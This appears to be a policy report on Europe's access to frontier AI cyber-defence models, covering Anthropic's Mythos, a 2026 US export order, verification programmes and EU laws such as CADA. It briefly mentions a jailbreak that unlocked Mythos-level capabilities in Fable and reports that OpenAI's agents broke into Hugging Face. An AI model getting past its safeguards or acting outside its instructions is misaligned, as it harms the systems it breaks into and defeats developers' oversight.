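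If Glasswing can include only a few organisations, it makes sense to start with companies whose software everybody uses. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a hospital in Linz benefits as much as one in Ohio. Europeans therefore benefited from Glasswing before any EU organisation belonged to it.

That benefit does not extend to software that only Europeans make or run, such as Velmar's routers or the control systems of a German waterworks. The European complaint is justified for such software. Safety is a reason to admit few organisations, but a European manufacturer that meets the same security requirements as an American one is no more dangerous. In April, Anthropic may have chosen companies it already knew because that was quicker than vetting strangers. A process in which the others had to lobby for access is harder to defend. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*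 (2026) describes two months of such lobbying behind the scenes.

### ENISA's wait for Mythos

In May, OpenAI offered the EU its cyber model, and 30 MEPs pressed for ENISA to test the new models. The Commission was also negotiating with Anthropic. Anthropic offered ENISA access in late May, after EU officials met the company's executives in San Francisco, and the offer became public around 1 June.

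The two sides still had to agree on terms. Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos* reports that one open question was how much access Anthropic would gain to EU systems through Mythos. The concern is reasonable because a model that runs on the developer's servers receives whatever code and network data its user submits, and ENISA might submit details of weaknesses in European networks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) describes months of wrangling over the type and scope of access, which the US order of 12 June complicated.

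On 10 September, 156 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports that selected partners had received Mythos 5 about three months earlier. By then there was a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. According to Bloomberg's source, the UK institute did not get it either, so even the best-connected public tester in Europe could not count on access to the next model.

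OpenAI gave ENISA access faster, providing GPT-6 Astra about a week after the model's September launch, according to Punto Informatico's *L'Europa mette alla prova Mythos 5 e GPT-6 Astra*.

As in the Velmar example, a delay of a few months can decide whether hospitals finish patching before a comparable open-weight model appears.

### The US order of 12 June

Three days after Axios reported the launch of Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for the general public, the US government stopped both models. In a letter dated 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Mythos or Fable to any destination in the world or to any "foreign person", including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic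 warned of curbs on top AI models*.

Anthropic could not separate customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone the same day. Its other models stayed available (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

The letter did not explain the danger. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had found what the government considered a jailbreak that unlocked Mythos-level capabilities in Fable. Anthropic called the technique narrow. In a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, the company described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which a defender would also do.

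Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the Commerce Department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq, gives reasons to doubt that these provisions go as far as the order did. The department had not previously treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its parameters or source code, as controlled technology. It had also written in three advisory opinions, from 2009 to 2014, that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked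 that power. The second provision concerns particular countries, whereas the order covered all foreigners, including people in Europe.

A customer with employees in Canada went to court, but the order had already achieved its purpose because Anthropic obeyed it within hours. A judgment takes far longer, so a US order that courts might later overturn disrupts European users about as much as one they would uphold.

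The government relaxed the ban in two steps. On 26 June it exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the ban on Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored the model to a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day. Bloomberg reports that foreign institutions' access to Mythos was still unresolved even then.

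Before the ban ended, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. This gave the US government a continuing role in releases without a new law.

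In June the White House asked OpenAI, without issuing an order, to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners at first. OpenAI complied but said this should not become the long-term default. Its CEO, Sam Altman, said he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected to the procedure and wants a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

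### The programmes in December 2026

Since 6 October, European organisations have been able to get access to Mythos models without an invitation to Glasswing. All three tiers of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) include Mythos 5.1 and its successor, Mythos 5.2.

| Tier | Main functions | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Respond to attacks, analyse malicious software, check whether a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | 2 days |
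| Red Team Access | Write exploits, carry out authorised break-in tests | Organisations | 75 | 2 weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Attack critical systems such as power grids, with the owner's permission | Organisations | 25 | None |

Suppose the hospital in Linz wants to search its systems for flaws. It applies for Defense Access with its legal name, address and registration number, describes its security work and verifies the identity of the person applying. It must also confirm that staff log in with a second factor and that it replaces, every seven days, the keys its software uses to reach the model. From 15 December, logins must also resist phishing, and the hospital can no longer use long-lived keys. A large hospital can probably manage this, but a small one with two technicians may find the security requirements harder than the application.

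If the hospital wants someone to break into its network as a criminal would, it can hire a testing company. That company needs Red Team Access and a separate approval to work for clients. The hospital receives the findings but never uses the model. For many small operators, this may be the most practical way to benefit from Mythos. Since August, companies have also been able to use Mythos 5 through Anthropic's product Claude Security, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

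In return, Anthropic normally keeps users' data to check for misuse. Some organisations are exempt, and Anthropic plans to let eligible customers store the data in a cloud they control. Until then, a ministry that uses the programme may have to let an American company keep a record of its security weaknesses.

The October terms also contain grounds for refusal that could affect Europeans. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that it could pass the capabilities on or be forced to give others access. The company is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence services or the police. Spain's CCN-CERT, which protects public bodies, is part of the national intelligence service, so it might face more questions than a hospital.

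Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Members of Glasswing, the mostly American group from April, move to this tier without a new review for current models, which gives them a head start. Anthropic says most operators of critical infrastructure don't need this tier, which is probably right for ordinary defence. But a European grid operator that wants to test its own control systems against the most realistic attack has to accept that American officials take part in the decision on its access.

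OpenAI also verifies security researchers and organisations before giving them the models with the strongest cyber functions. AppSec Santa (2026), a newsletter for security professionals, reported that OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders on 30 April under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Both companies check the user's identity because they cannot judge a request well enough from its content alone. For EU authorities, the clearest difference between the companies so far has been how quickly they gave access, though one agency's experience is weak evidence of how either company treats a hospital or a router maker.

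### If the company refuses or withdraws access

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a customer's access at its own discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. If an automated warning is wrong, a hospital could lose access to the model during a cyberattack.

The AI Act does not create a duty to supply. Competition law could in theory create one, because Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. The Court of Justice has generally treated a refusal to supply as abusive only if the product is indispensable, the refusal eliminates competition and the company has no objective justification. A European security company whose rivals have Mythos might try this argument, but it would struggle as long as OpenAI offers a comparable model, and Anthropic could cite safety as its justification. The hospital would have an even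 weaker case, since it does not compete with anyone in AI.

EU law is more useful for preparing customers for a loss of access. Under DORA, banks must have an exit strategy for technology services that support critical or important functions. A customer can also negotiate a notice period in which the developer must explain its concerns and let a person review them before closing the account. A large bank may get such a clause, but a single hospital probably won't.

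### If the US government forbids it

A contract does not protect customers when the developer's own government imposes a ban. Running the model on servers in Frankfurt would not have helped in June either, because the order applied to every destination and every foreign person.

The EU has two laws against foreign pressure, but neither fits this situation well. The Blocking Statute forbids European companies to comply with certain American laws, mainly sanctions on Cuba and Iran. Even if the Commission added export controls on AI models to the list, the statute could not make a company in California restore access to a model. The Anti-Coercion Instrument allows the EU to retaliate, for example with tariffs, when another country uses trade measures to force a political decision on it. The June order covered the whole world and demanded nothing of Europe, so the instrument would be relevant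 only if the US offered to restore a model in exchange for a concession such as weaker enforcement of the AI Act. Even then, retaliation would take months.

Such an order could also stop the AI Office from testing a model. Its officials are foreign persons under US law, so Anthropic would have needed an American licence to let them test Mythos in June. Since August, a developer in that position would have to choose between a European fine and American criminal penalties, and it would almost certainly follow US law. The Commission could then ban the model from the EU market, but a ban would be pointless if Europeans had already lost access to it.

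### Whether the power to evaluate helps defenders

ENISA got access to Mythos 5 for testing through negotiation, and the Commission credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. Punto Informatico wrongly presents the tests as an early application of Article 55 of the AI Act. The power to demand access for evaluation comes from Article 92 and belongs to the Commission. The Commission's new powers may have made Anthropic more willing to agree, but there is no public evidence of that.

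The AI Office's power to evaluate models can now apply more widely than it did in the summer. If European customers receive Mythos 5.1 through the verification programme, the model is on the EU market, and the AI Office can demand to evaluate it.

This gives defenders very little direct help. The Commission may use its access to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, but cannot pass it on to a power company that wants to search its own network for flaws. Defenders can benefit indirectly if evaluators come across an unknown flaw in a real product during a test and tell its maker. If evaluators find that a new model is much better at attacking routers, ENISA can also warn operators to close unnecessary access before criminals have a similar tool.

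A bolder argument relies on Article 93, which lets the Commission require measures against a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concerns. Giving Velmar early access could be such a measure, since it would leave fewer flaws for attackers to find. The provider could answer that keeping the model from everyone also reduces the risk, but that answer becomes weaker as open-weight models catch up. The Commission does not appear to have tried this argument, and a court might find that it turns a safety rule into a duty to do business.

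### The planned European Blueprint

The Commission's main response to the access problem is the European Blueprint for structured access. In the Action Plan, the Commission promised the Blueprint for the last quarter of 2026, but it does not appear to have published it by early December.

The Blueprint will describe how developers can grant model access to EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security companies and researchers. It should contain criteria for each group, a way to identify who qualifies and security rules for those who get access. The European Commission also wants developers to announce planned programmes early, and organisations with access to share what they learn.

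None of this will bind developers. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) criticised the Action Plan for offering mostly recommendations and relying on negotiated access, which exposes Europe's technological dependence. The criticism is fair, but voluntary arrangements have had some results. ENISA got access to Mythos even though Anthropic had no duty to provide it, and in October Anthropic published much of the information the Commission had found missing in July, including the company's evidence requirements and target times.

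The Blueprint could still save time. Anthropic and the EU spent more than three months on the terms of ENISA's access. If the Commission and ENISA prepared a standard agreement on confidentiality and data storage, and a list of organisations that meet the security criteria, the next developer could start from those. Developers would have some reason to cooperate, because the Commission intends the Blueprint to support the Code of Practice. A provider could cite the Blueprint in its Model Report as one of its measures against misuse.

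For general use of frontier models, the Commission will explore joint procurement with member states. Cost is probably not the main obstacle. Anthropic announced a price for Mythos Preview of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A national CSIRT that submitted 2 billion tokens of code and received 100 million in return would pay $62,500, and all 27 countries together would pay about $1.7 million. Joint procurement would be more useful for bargaining, because 27 governments together could insist on a notice period, data storage in Europe and the right to share findings. Sharing findings would mean they don't all pay to search the same open source component.

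The Blueprint should also include contingency measures in case a company or a foreign government restricts or withdraws a model. Users had no warning in June, so any plan has to work on the same day. The obvious replacement is another American model, which would have worked then because the order named only Anthropic's two models. But the White House was limiting GPT-5.6 in the same month, so the newest alternative might not have been available to Europeans. The other option is an open-weight model, which operators could install in advance. They could also keep copies of all findings on their own systems and switch off the American model for a day each year to see which tasks they can still do.

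## What technological sovereignty means and what the proposed laws would change

Operators can prepare to lose access to an American model, but doing so does not stop a foreign government from cutting off access by order. The European Parliament called for more technological sovereignty in a resolution of 22 January 2026. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on European technological sovereignty* (2026) links this demand to Europe's reliance on foreign digital infrastructure. On 3 June the Commission proposed a technological sovereignty package of laws and strategies. Its centrepiece, the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), mentions sovereignty 72 times without defining it, according to *72 mentions of “sovereignty,” zero definitions* (Szczepanski, 2026).

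### Authority, access and capacity

People use "technological sovereignty" to mean three things: authority to set and enforce rules, assured access to technology made by others without fear that they will withdraw it, and the capacity to make that technology oneself. A government can have some of these without the others. In April 2026, for example, the British government could test Mythos but had no power to demand access, while the EU had the AI Act but no access to the model.

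| | Misuse by criminals or states | Model acting outside its instructions | Loss of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Reduces it if the developer is within reach; does little about models already downloaded | Reduces it, if the law covers testing | Leaves it, and may make it worse |
| Assured access | Lets defenders repair flaws sooner; does not stop attackers | Leaves it | Reduces it for as long as the supplier keeps its promise |
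| Capacity | Same benefit for defenders, but criminals could misuse the European model too | Leaves it for foreign models and adds European ones that could escape | Reduces it most, if the European model is good enough |

Sevenard and Cook (2026), in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, argue that European decision-makers confuse the capacity to make rules with the capacity to shape the future. The criticism is fair for loss of access, because fining companies does not give Europe a model of its own, but it is less convincing for the other two risks. A European rival to Mythos would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face. Preventing that was up to OpenAI, and a regulator can force a careless developer to take more care.

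### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (CADA, 2026) defines frontier AI as models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "approach, reach or exceed the current state of the art", together with systems built on them. The AI Act's test for systemic risk is narrower, so a model six months behind the best could be frontier AI under CADA without being subject to the AI Act's safety duties. The wider definition makes sense because its purpose is to identify projects that deserve support, and it would let a European project qualify without leading the world.

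The Commission could recognise a "frontier AI priority project" if at least three member states take part and pool computing time. The EU would then at least match the states' contribution, as far as its share of Europe's public supercomputers allows. If three states each gave 2 million hours on AI chips, the EU would add at least 6 million hours, or whatever it had available if that was less. The proposal names cybersecurity as a key sector for frontier projects. It allows EU programmes to fund these projects but does not guarantee money for salaries or data.

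Most of the dispute over CADA is about how public bodies buy cloud services. The proposal would sort these services into four assurance levels. The table is based on Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026), which also gives the Commission's estimate of how many public-sector uses fall under each level.

| Level | Main requirements | Who checks | Expected share of uses |
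|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider, infrastructure and customer data in the EU | The provider itself | 70% |
| 2 | Relevant staff and subcontractors also in the EU; foreign-controlled providers must show safeguards against foreign access to data and disruption of the service | Independent auditor | 20% |
| 3 | Staff are EU citizens; no foreign control, with limited exceptions | Independent auditor | 9% |
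| 4 | No foreign control at all; provider controls critical software and its long-term development | Independent auditor | 1% |

Each member state would have a year from CADA's entry into force to identify public activities that help preserve public order, in the NIS2 sectors and in areas such as defence and policing. It would assign each activity Level 2, 3 or 4. All other public bodies would use Level 1 services. If an assessment showed that a public body needed a different cloud service, the body would have at most 12 months to switch. If CADA entered into force on 1 January 2028, the assessments would be due by January 2029, and some bodies could still be switching at the end of that year.

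Private companies would not have to follow the levels, but Article 31 would let the Commission later require private operators in highly critical sectors, such as energy and banking, to assess impacts and take protective measures.

### Whether CADA would reach American models

CADA uses the NIS2 definition of cloud computing, which very probably covers a model that its developer hosts for customers. The proposal would therefore apply to many American models when a public body buys access to them, although it doesn't mention where models come from.

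Suppose the hospital in Linz is public and Austria assigns its work to Level 2. If the hospital wanted to buy Mythos from Anthropic, the service would first have to pass an audit showing that the American government cannot disrupt it. Anthropic would struggle to show this because it switched the model off on the day of the US order in June 2026. A Level 1 buyer, such as a library service, could buy from an American developer more easily, because the developer could meet that level with a European subsidiary and European data centres.

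The result could differ if the hospital bought a finished security product that contained an American model. Public buyers of innovative AI systems would have to give some credit for a bidder's contribution to the European AI ecosystem. But this criterion must be "ancillary and not decisive", so an American product could still win. An American developer could also license its model to a European cloud company that runs it in its own data centres. A US order could end the licence and the updates, but Americans could not switch the model off themselves. Few developers of the strongest models are likely to agree, since each extra copy of the parameters is another that could be stolen.

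Level 3 has an exception for providers from "associated third countries". To qualify, a country must have no measures that could compel a provider to disrupt its service or impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. *EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* argues that these conditions exclude the United States and any other ally with export controls, and that under CADA Europe would therefore give up the best AI in defence and intelligence, where it needs that AI most.

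The first half of this argument is right, at least on a literal reading of the conditions, but the second half goes too far. A public body could buy an unrecognised service if no comparable one exists, if a similar tender in the previous year failed, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. Any one of these grounds is enough, so a defence ministry would not need a failed tender first. It would have to show that nothing comparable to Mythos exists, which becomes harder as European and open-weight alternatives improve.

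A state could also reduce the problem by dividing the work, since the sensitive part is usually the data. Its security agency could use an American model to search open source components, which reveal nothing about its network, and keep the network's plans on a European service.

The think tank ECIPE estimates that CADA would cost €115 billion over ten years, about six times the Commission's upper estimate of €18 billion, according to ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims*. CCIA Europe, a trade body whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, paid for the study. Up to €80 billion of the total would fall on the private sector, and much of that presumably depends on whether the Commission uses its power under Article 31 to extend the rules to private operators. The study is therefore better evidence against using that power broadly than against rules for public bodies.

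In early December, CADA was still some way from becoming law, since the Parliament and the Council both had to agree to it. The two MEPs in charge of it, Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot, had presented a joint draft report on 11 November, but this was not yet the Parliament's position. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) explains that the MEPs build on the four levels but want common standards and accredited auditors, because they fear "label shopping" and "sovereignty washing". The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several European stakeholders support the proposal, while critics, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory.

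Governments can buy European services without waiting for the proposed laws. In April 2026 the Commission awarded four sovereign-cloud contracts worth up to €180 million over six years, according to The News International's *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty*. The winners were groups led by Post Telecom of Luxembourg and Proximus of Belgium, along with Germany's StackIT and France's Scaleway. The contracts give the Commission access to European computers, which can run any model whose parameters it can obtain.

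### The revised Cybersecurity Act

The current Cybersecurity Act lets ENISA prepare certification schemes, under which an assessor confirms that a product or service meets a security standard. Member states can require operators covered by NIS2 to use certified products. Inside Privacy describes the system as not well developed. The revision the Commission proposed in January 2026 would make new schemes easier to create.

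CADA requires certification for Levels 2 to 4, but ENISA has not finished its certification scheme for cloud services. Until it does, few cloud companies may be able to reach those levels. Certification would not have kept Mythos running in June, however. An assessor can check how well a service withstands attackers, but the Commission considers certification unsuitable for addressing the risk that a government orders the provider to stop the service.

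The revision would go further on suppliers by letting the Commission designate individual suppliers as high-risk, and whole countries as a cybersecurity concern, based on EU risk assessments. The Commission could then restrict or ban certain products, limit data transfers, or require vetted staff to run a service. Telecoms operators would have three years to remove designated suppliers' equipment from their 5G networks.

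These powers could in theory apply to an American model, but the Commission would first have to designate the developer or the United States. It is hard to imagine the Commission doing so while member states rely on American security guarantees. Even if it did, the remedy would be to restrict the model, which would not help a hospital that fears losing access to it.

China is a more plausible target, but designating it could also restrict models that European defenders run themselves. A small state's CSIRT might keep Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own computers as a fallback because nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy. If the Commission restricted software from Chinese suppliers and the restriction covered downloaded parameters, the CSIRT would lose that fallback. An offline copy on a separate network is much less dangerous than Chinese equipment that its maker can update remotely, so the Commission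 should treat the two differently.

The revision was still a proposal when Inside Privacy wrote about it, after the Action Plan came out in July. It too needs approval from both the Parliament and the Council.

### Build a European model

The Commission's support for building frontier models in Europe has varied. Its July Action Plan, as quoted by Sevenard and Cook, said Europe must "develop its own sovereign general-purpose frontier AI capabilities". On 16 September its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said Europe did not have to develop the frontier technology to get the most value from it. Digital Magazin's *Cloud* connects her speech with the views of Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI and chairman of Siemens, who wants to put less effort into frontier models and more into using AI in industry.

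Von der Leyen is probably right about factories. If a model from last year cuts waste by 5%, it still does so after a competitor buys a better one. But a model used for cyber defence is much less useful if the attacker has a better one. Von der Leyen said that Europe needs its own computing capacity for national security, but that capacity alone would not give defenders a model as good as the attacker's.

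A European developer would also be foreign to most Europeans. Because national security remains each member state's responsibility, the French government might try to stop other countries from using a French model during a crisis. EU law would make this harder than it was for the US government in June, though not impossible. CADA's requirement that three states take part in a priority project would help, provided each state receives a copy of the model's parameters.

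### Secure access by agreement

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, which a group of independent experts published in September 2026, treats guaranteed access to frontier AI as essential. It covers both foreign and European models but focuses on access to foreign ones, because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. It also includes measures for economic strength and safety.

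A developer can promise a hospital three months' notice, but it cannot guarantee that its government will let it keep the promise. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* therefore suggests a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over AI export controls before they escalate. It notes that the Netherlands, Germany and other allies control parts of the semiconductor supply chain that America needs. In June, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also asked the G7 for an international coalition with structured access to advanced models. They wanted the United States to lead it, so Europe would take part but probably have no veto.

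*EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* proposes a more ambitious plan to make the US depend on Europe too. If Europe built enough data centres for US companies to serve American customers from there, a cut-off would hurt Americans. But an export order restricts who may use a model, so the data centres could keep serving Americans after Europeans lost access. Europe would gain leverage only if it were willing to shut down the data centres in response. The June order also hurt American customers, yet the US government kept it in force for 18 days.

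An agreement is still worth having. It could require consultation before any restriction and automatically exempt hospitals, CSIRTs and ENISA. The US government exempted "trusted partners" within two weeks in June, so a list of exempt organisations is workable. Europe needs to get its defenders onto that list in advance.

### Run open-weight models in Europe

A model on a European server is the only kind that no American official or company can switch off, but it still lags several months behind closed models.

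Europe would also still depend on future releases. If Z.ai kept its next model closed, the CSIRT would still have GLM-5.2, but the model would become less useful as attackers adopted newer tools. Open weights therefore protect well against a cut-off lasting weeks but rather poorly against one lasting years. They are most useful as a reserve that operators install and test before they need it.

### Implement existing law first

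The Commission's preferred course would help regardless of who makes the models. Network separation and offline backups limit the damage from an attack whether the attacker used Mythos or GLM-5.3, and a hospital can adopt both measures without the US government's permission. Governments can also start on this course now, while CADA's first risk assessments are probably years away.

But implementation does not give defenders a model, and some of them will need one to keep up with the number of flaws that attackers can find. The four approaches compete for money and staff more than they contradict one another. Patching and network separation would probably protect a hospital sooner than training a European model with the same money. But if governments spend all their money on such measures, Europe will be just as dependent in 2030 as it is now.

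### Enforcing the law against companies Europe depends on

The Commission may soon open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, while ENISA relies on both companies for access to their models. A developer that objects to enforcement could delay its next release in Europe, and the US government, if it objects, could impose tariffs or issue a new order like the one in June.

Other EU rules have already led American companies to withhold or delay products, and the US government to retaliate or threaten to. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal Llama model from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Apple delayed several AI features there the same year because of the Digital Markets Act. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and chip export restrictions against countries that regulate American technology companies. That December, the US Trade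 Representative threatened European service companies, including Mistral AI and Capgemini, and the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, from entering the country over his role in regulating online platforms.

The evidence on frontier models since August 2026 is more encouraging. OpenAI gave ENISA its new model in September, after the AI Office had begun asking questions. Anthropic opened its verification programme to European organisations in October, during the inquiry into its incidents. These cases show only that questions did not end cooperation, because neither company has yet faced a fine or a restriction.

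Market size gives the EU some leverage over developers. Suppose Halvard's sales are steady at €12 billion a year, a fifth of them in the EU. Leaving would cost it €2.4 billion a year in sales, compared with a maximum fine of €360 million. But if chips are scarce, Halvard can sell customers elsewhere the computing capacity that Europeans no longer use. If this replaces 80% of the lost sales, leaving costs only €480 million a year.

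Delaying a release would cost even less. If a new model would raise Halvard's European sales by 10%, releasing it there three months late would cost the company about €60 million, a sixth of the maximum fine. The Code of Practice also lists staged access as a safety measure, so Halvard could describe the delay as caution, and officials would find it hard to prove otherwise. Quiet delays are therefore a more realistic danger than an exit.

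The EU has less leverage over the US government, because the government does not lose the sales. The Anti-Coercion Instrument would also be of little use if the US cited national security and asked for nothing in return.

Holding back on enforcement would not make Europe's access to models much more secure either. Europeans lost Mythos and Fable in June, before the AI Office could fine anyone. The Commission would give up some of its authority and still have no assured access. It would do better to have the AI Office decide enforcement cases on published criteria and leave access negotiations to other officials. The planned Blueprint could include a request that developers explain publicly whenever they release a model later in Europe than in the United States. Within a year or two, Europeans would then have a better idea of how much enforcement delays their access.

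## What it would take to build frontier models in Europe

Europe would depend less on American developers if it had a frontier model of its own. Building one takes chips, data centres with enough power, capital, skilled people and customers, and Europe is short of all five.

Much of the recent data comes from a blueprint that Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's industrial AI envoy, presented on 30 November 2026. The blueprint does not bind the Commission, which will take comments until 22 January 2027 and decide on next steps in March, according to Adevărul's *Europa vrea să recupereze decalajul față de SUA și China*. The European Ombudsman has opened an inquiry into Snabe's possible conflicts of interest. Mediafax's *Europa poate învinge SUA și China în cursa inteligenței artificiale industriale* reports that he has suspended several outside roles, including a seat on a Google Cloud advisory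 board.

### Chips

The EU makes less than 10% of the world's semiconductors. According to Mayer Brown, it depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced ones, including AI chips. The National's *'Making our own choices'* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to raise Europe's share to 20% by 2030, at an estimated cost of €120 billion. But the target covers all semiconductors, so Europe could meet it by making chips for cars and washing machines while still importing all its AI chips.

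Snabe proposes a European Chip Design House, which Key4biz's *AI industriale, presentato il piano di Snabe per l’Europa* describes as serving "physical AI", meaning robots and other machines. Its chips would not replace those used to train large models, and the design house would still need a factory to make its chips.

For the next several years, a European frontier model would run on American chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help European data centres get them, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Even projects that companies advertise as sovereign rely on them. SAP's *Industrial AI Made in Europe* (2025) describes an AI cloud in Munich that uses Nvidia's chips and began with a partnership of around €1 billion between Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia.

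Dependence on imported chips does harm more slowly than dependence on a hosted model. Mythos stopped working the day the US order arrived in June 2026, whereas chips already in Europe would keep working after an export ban. Europe would fall behind, but its hospitals would not immediately lose their tools. If a fifth of a data centre's working chips failed each year and could not be replaced, the centre would still have 80% of its capacity after one year and 51% after three.

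### Data centres and power

Data centres in the EU had a capacity of about 12 gigawatts in 2025. Mayer Brown expects 28 gigawatts by 2030, and the Commission wants 65 within the next decade. Most of the existing capacity is used for ordinary work such as storing files and running websites. Snabe's team estimates that by the end of 2026, two American sites with a combined 2.4 gigawatts will have more capacity dedicated to AI than all of Europe.

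Europe has less than 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Snabe wants it to have 15% by 2030. Europe would have to more than triple its capacity to reach that share, because the rest of the world is building too. Suppose the world has 100 units today, Europe has 5 of them, and the total grows fourfold by 2030. Europe would then need 60 of the 400 units, twelve times what it has now. It would have to build 55 of the 300 new units, or about 18% of the capacity added worldwide.

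Permits may delay this as much as a lack of money. Rzeczpospolita's *Europa zbuduje siedem gigafabryk AI. Polska chce zgarnąć jedną z nich* cites an industry association's finding that a data centre in Poland takes about 49 months to complete on average, including 25 months waiting for decisions, appeals and approvals. At that pace, a project that started in January 2027 would open in February 2031, after Snabe's deadline. If the authorities took only 12 months, as the association wants, it could open in January 2030. The association has an interest in faster permits, but even if it considerably overstates the delays, there is little time to spare.

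### Capital, people and customers

Europe attracted only 5 to 6% of the world's private investment in AI in the year before the blueprint. The European Commission estimates that sovereign frontier AI needs "hundreds of billions" of euros in investment, of which public budgets can cover only part.

Specialists are a smaller expense. Hiring 300 of them at €500,000 each would cost €150 million a year, half a percent of a €30 billion project. But people who know how to manage very large training runs want to work where those runs take place, so Europe probably has to offer them computing power before it can attract many of them. The Commission funds a network of Frontier AI Labs, and in 2025 it planned PhD fellowships under an AI Skills Academy, as Capacity's *Inside Brussels’ blueprint to triple AI infrastructure across the EU* reported. A doctorate takes three or four years, so the fellowships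 can do little for a model that Europe wants before 2030.

A developer also needs revenue from customers to fund its next model. In its Apply AI Strategy of October 2025, the European Commission reported that 13.5% of EU businesses used AI. A year later, Snabe put the share at about one in five, with most of the use in writing, marketing and office work. American companies hold about 70% of the EU cloud market, so much of what Europeans spend on AI helps fund American models.

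Customer spending could become Europe's largest source of capital. Mayer Brown puts European spending on foreign proprietary digital products and services at about €264 billion a year. Moving 5% of that to European suppliers would add €13.2 billion to their annual sales. The Cloud and AI Development Act would push public buyers toward European suppliers, but private companies will switch only if the European product is good enough.

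### What the EU has paid for, promised and proposed

The EU's programmes range from computers that already run to a fund that does not yet have a budget.

| Programme | Purpose | Sum | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Factories | Smaller computing centres attached to public supercomputers | €2 billion planned for the first 13 | 19 selected and in use or being set up |
| EUROPA consortium | An open source frontier model in all 24 EU languages | Computing time, no sum given | Selected |
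| Scaleup Europe Fund | Stakes in growing technology companies | €5 billion | First investment planned for 2026 |
| AI Gigafactories | Up to seven large computing centres | €30 billion, a third of it public | Open for bids; about €1 billion of EU money is firm |
| European Frontier AI Initiative | Research, recruitment and new companies, with France and Germany | None given | In preparation |
| Sovereign Tech Equity Fund | Large stakes in AI, quantum and other critical technology | €50 billion target | Proposed on 25 November; no budget |

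The Gigafactories matter most for training. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes four medium-sized sites with at least 75,000 AI chips each and three large ones with at least 100,000 each, for a total of at least 600,000. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the sites would more than double the EU's AI computing capacity. Under the assumption above, Europe needs a twelvefold increase.

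One large site could still train a very large model. If each chip delivers 8 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and half of the site's 100,000 chips work on one model for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, they perform 50,000 × 8 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations. That is about 30 times the threshold at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. A developer also needs computing power for failed experiments and for serving customers, but the calculation suggests that Europe needs a few well-used sites more than it needs 15% of the world's capacity.

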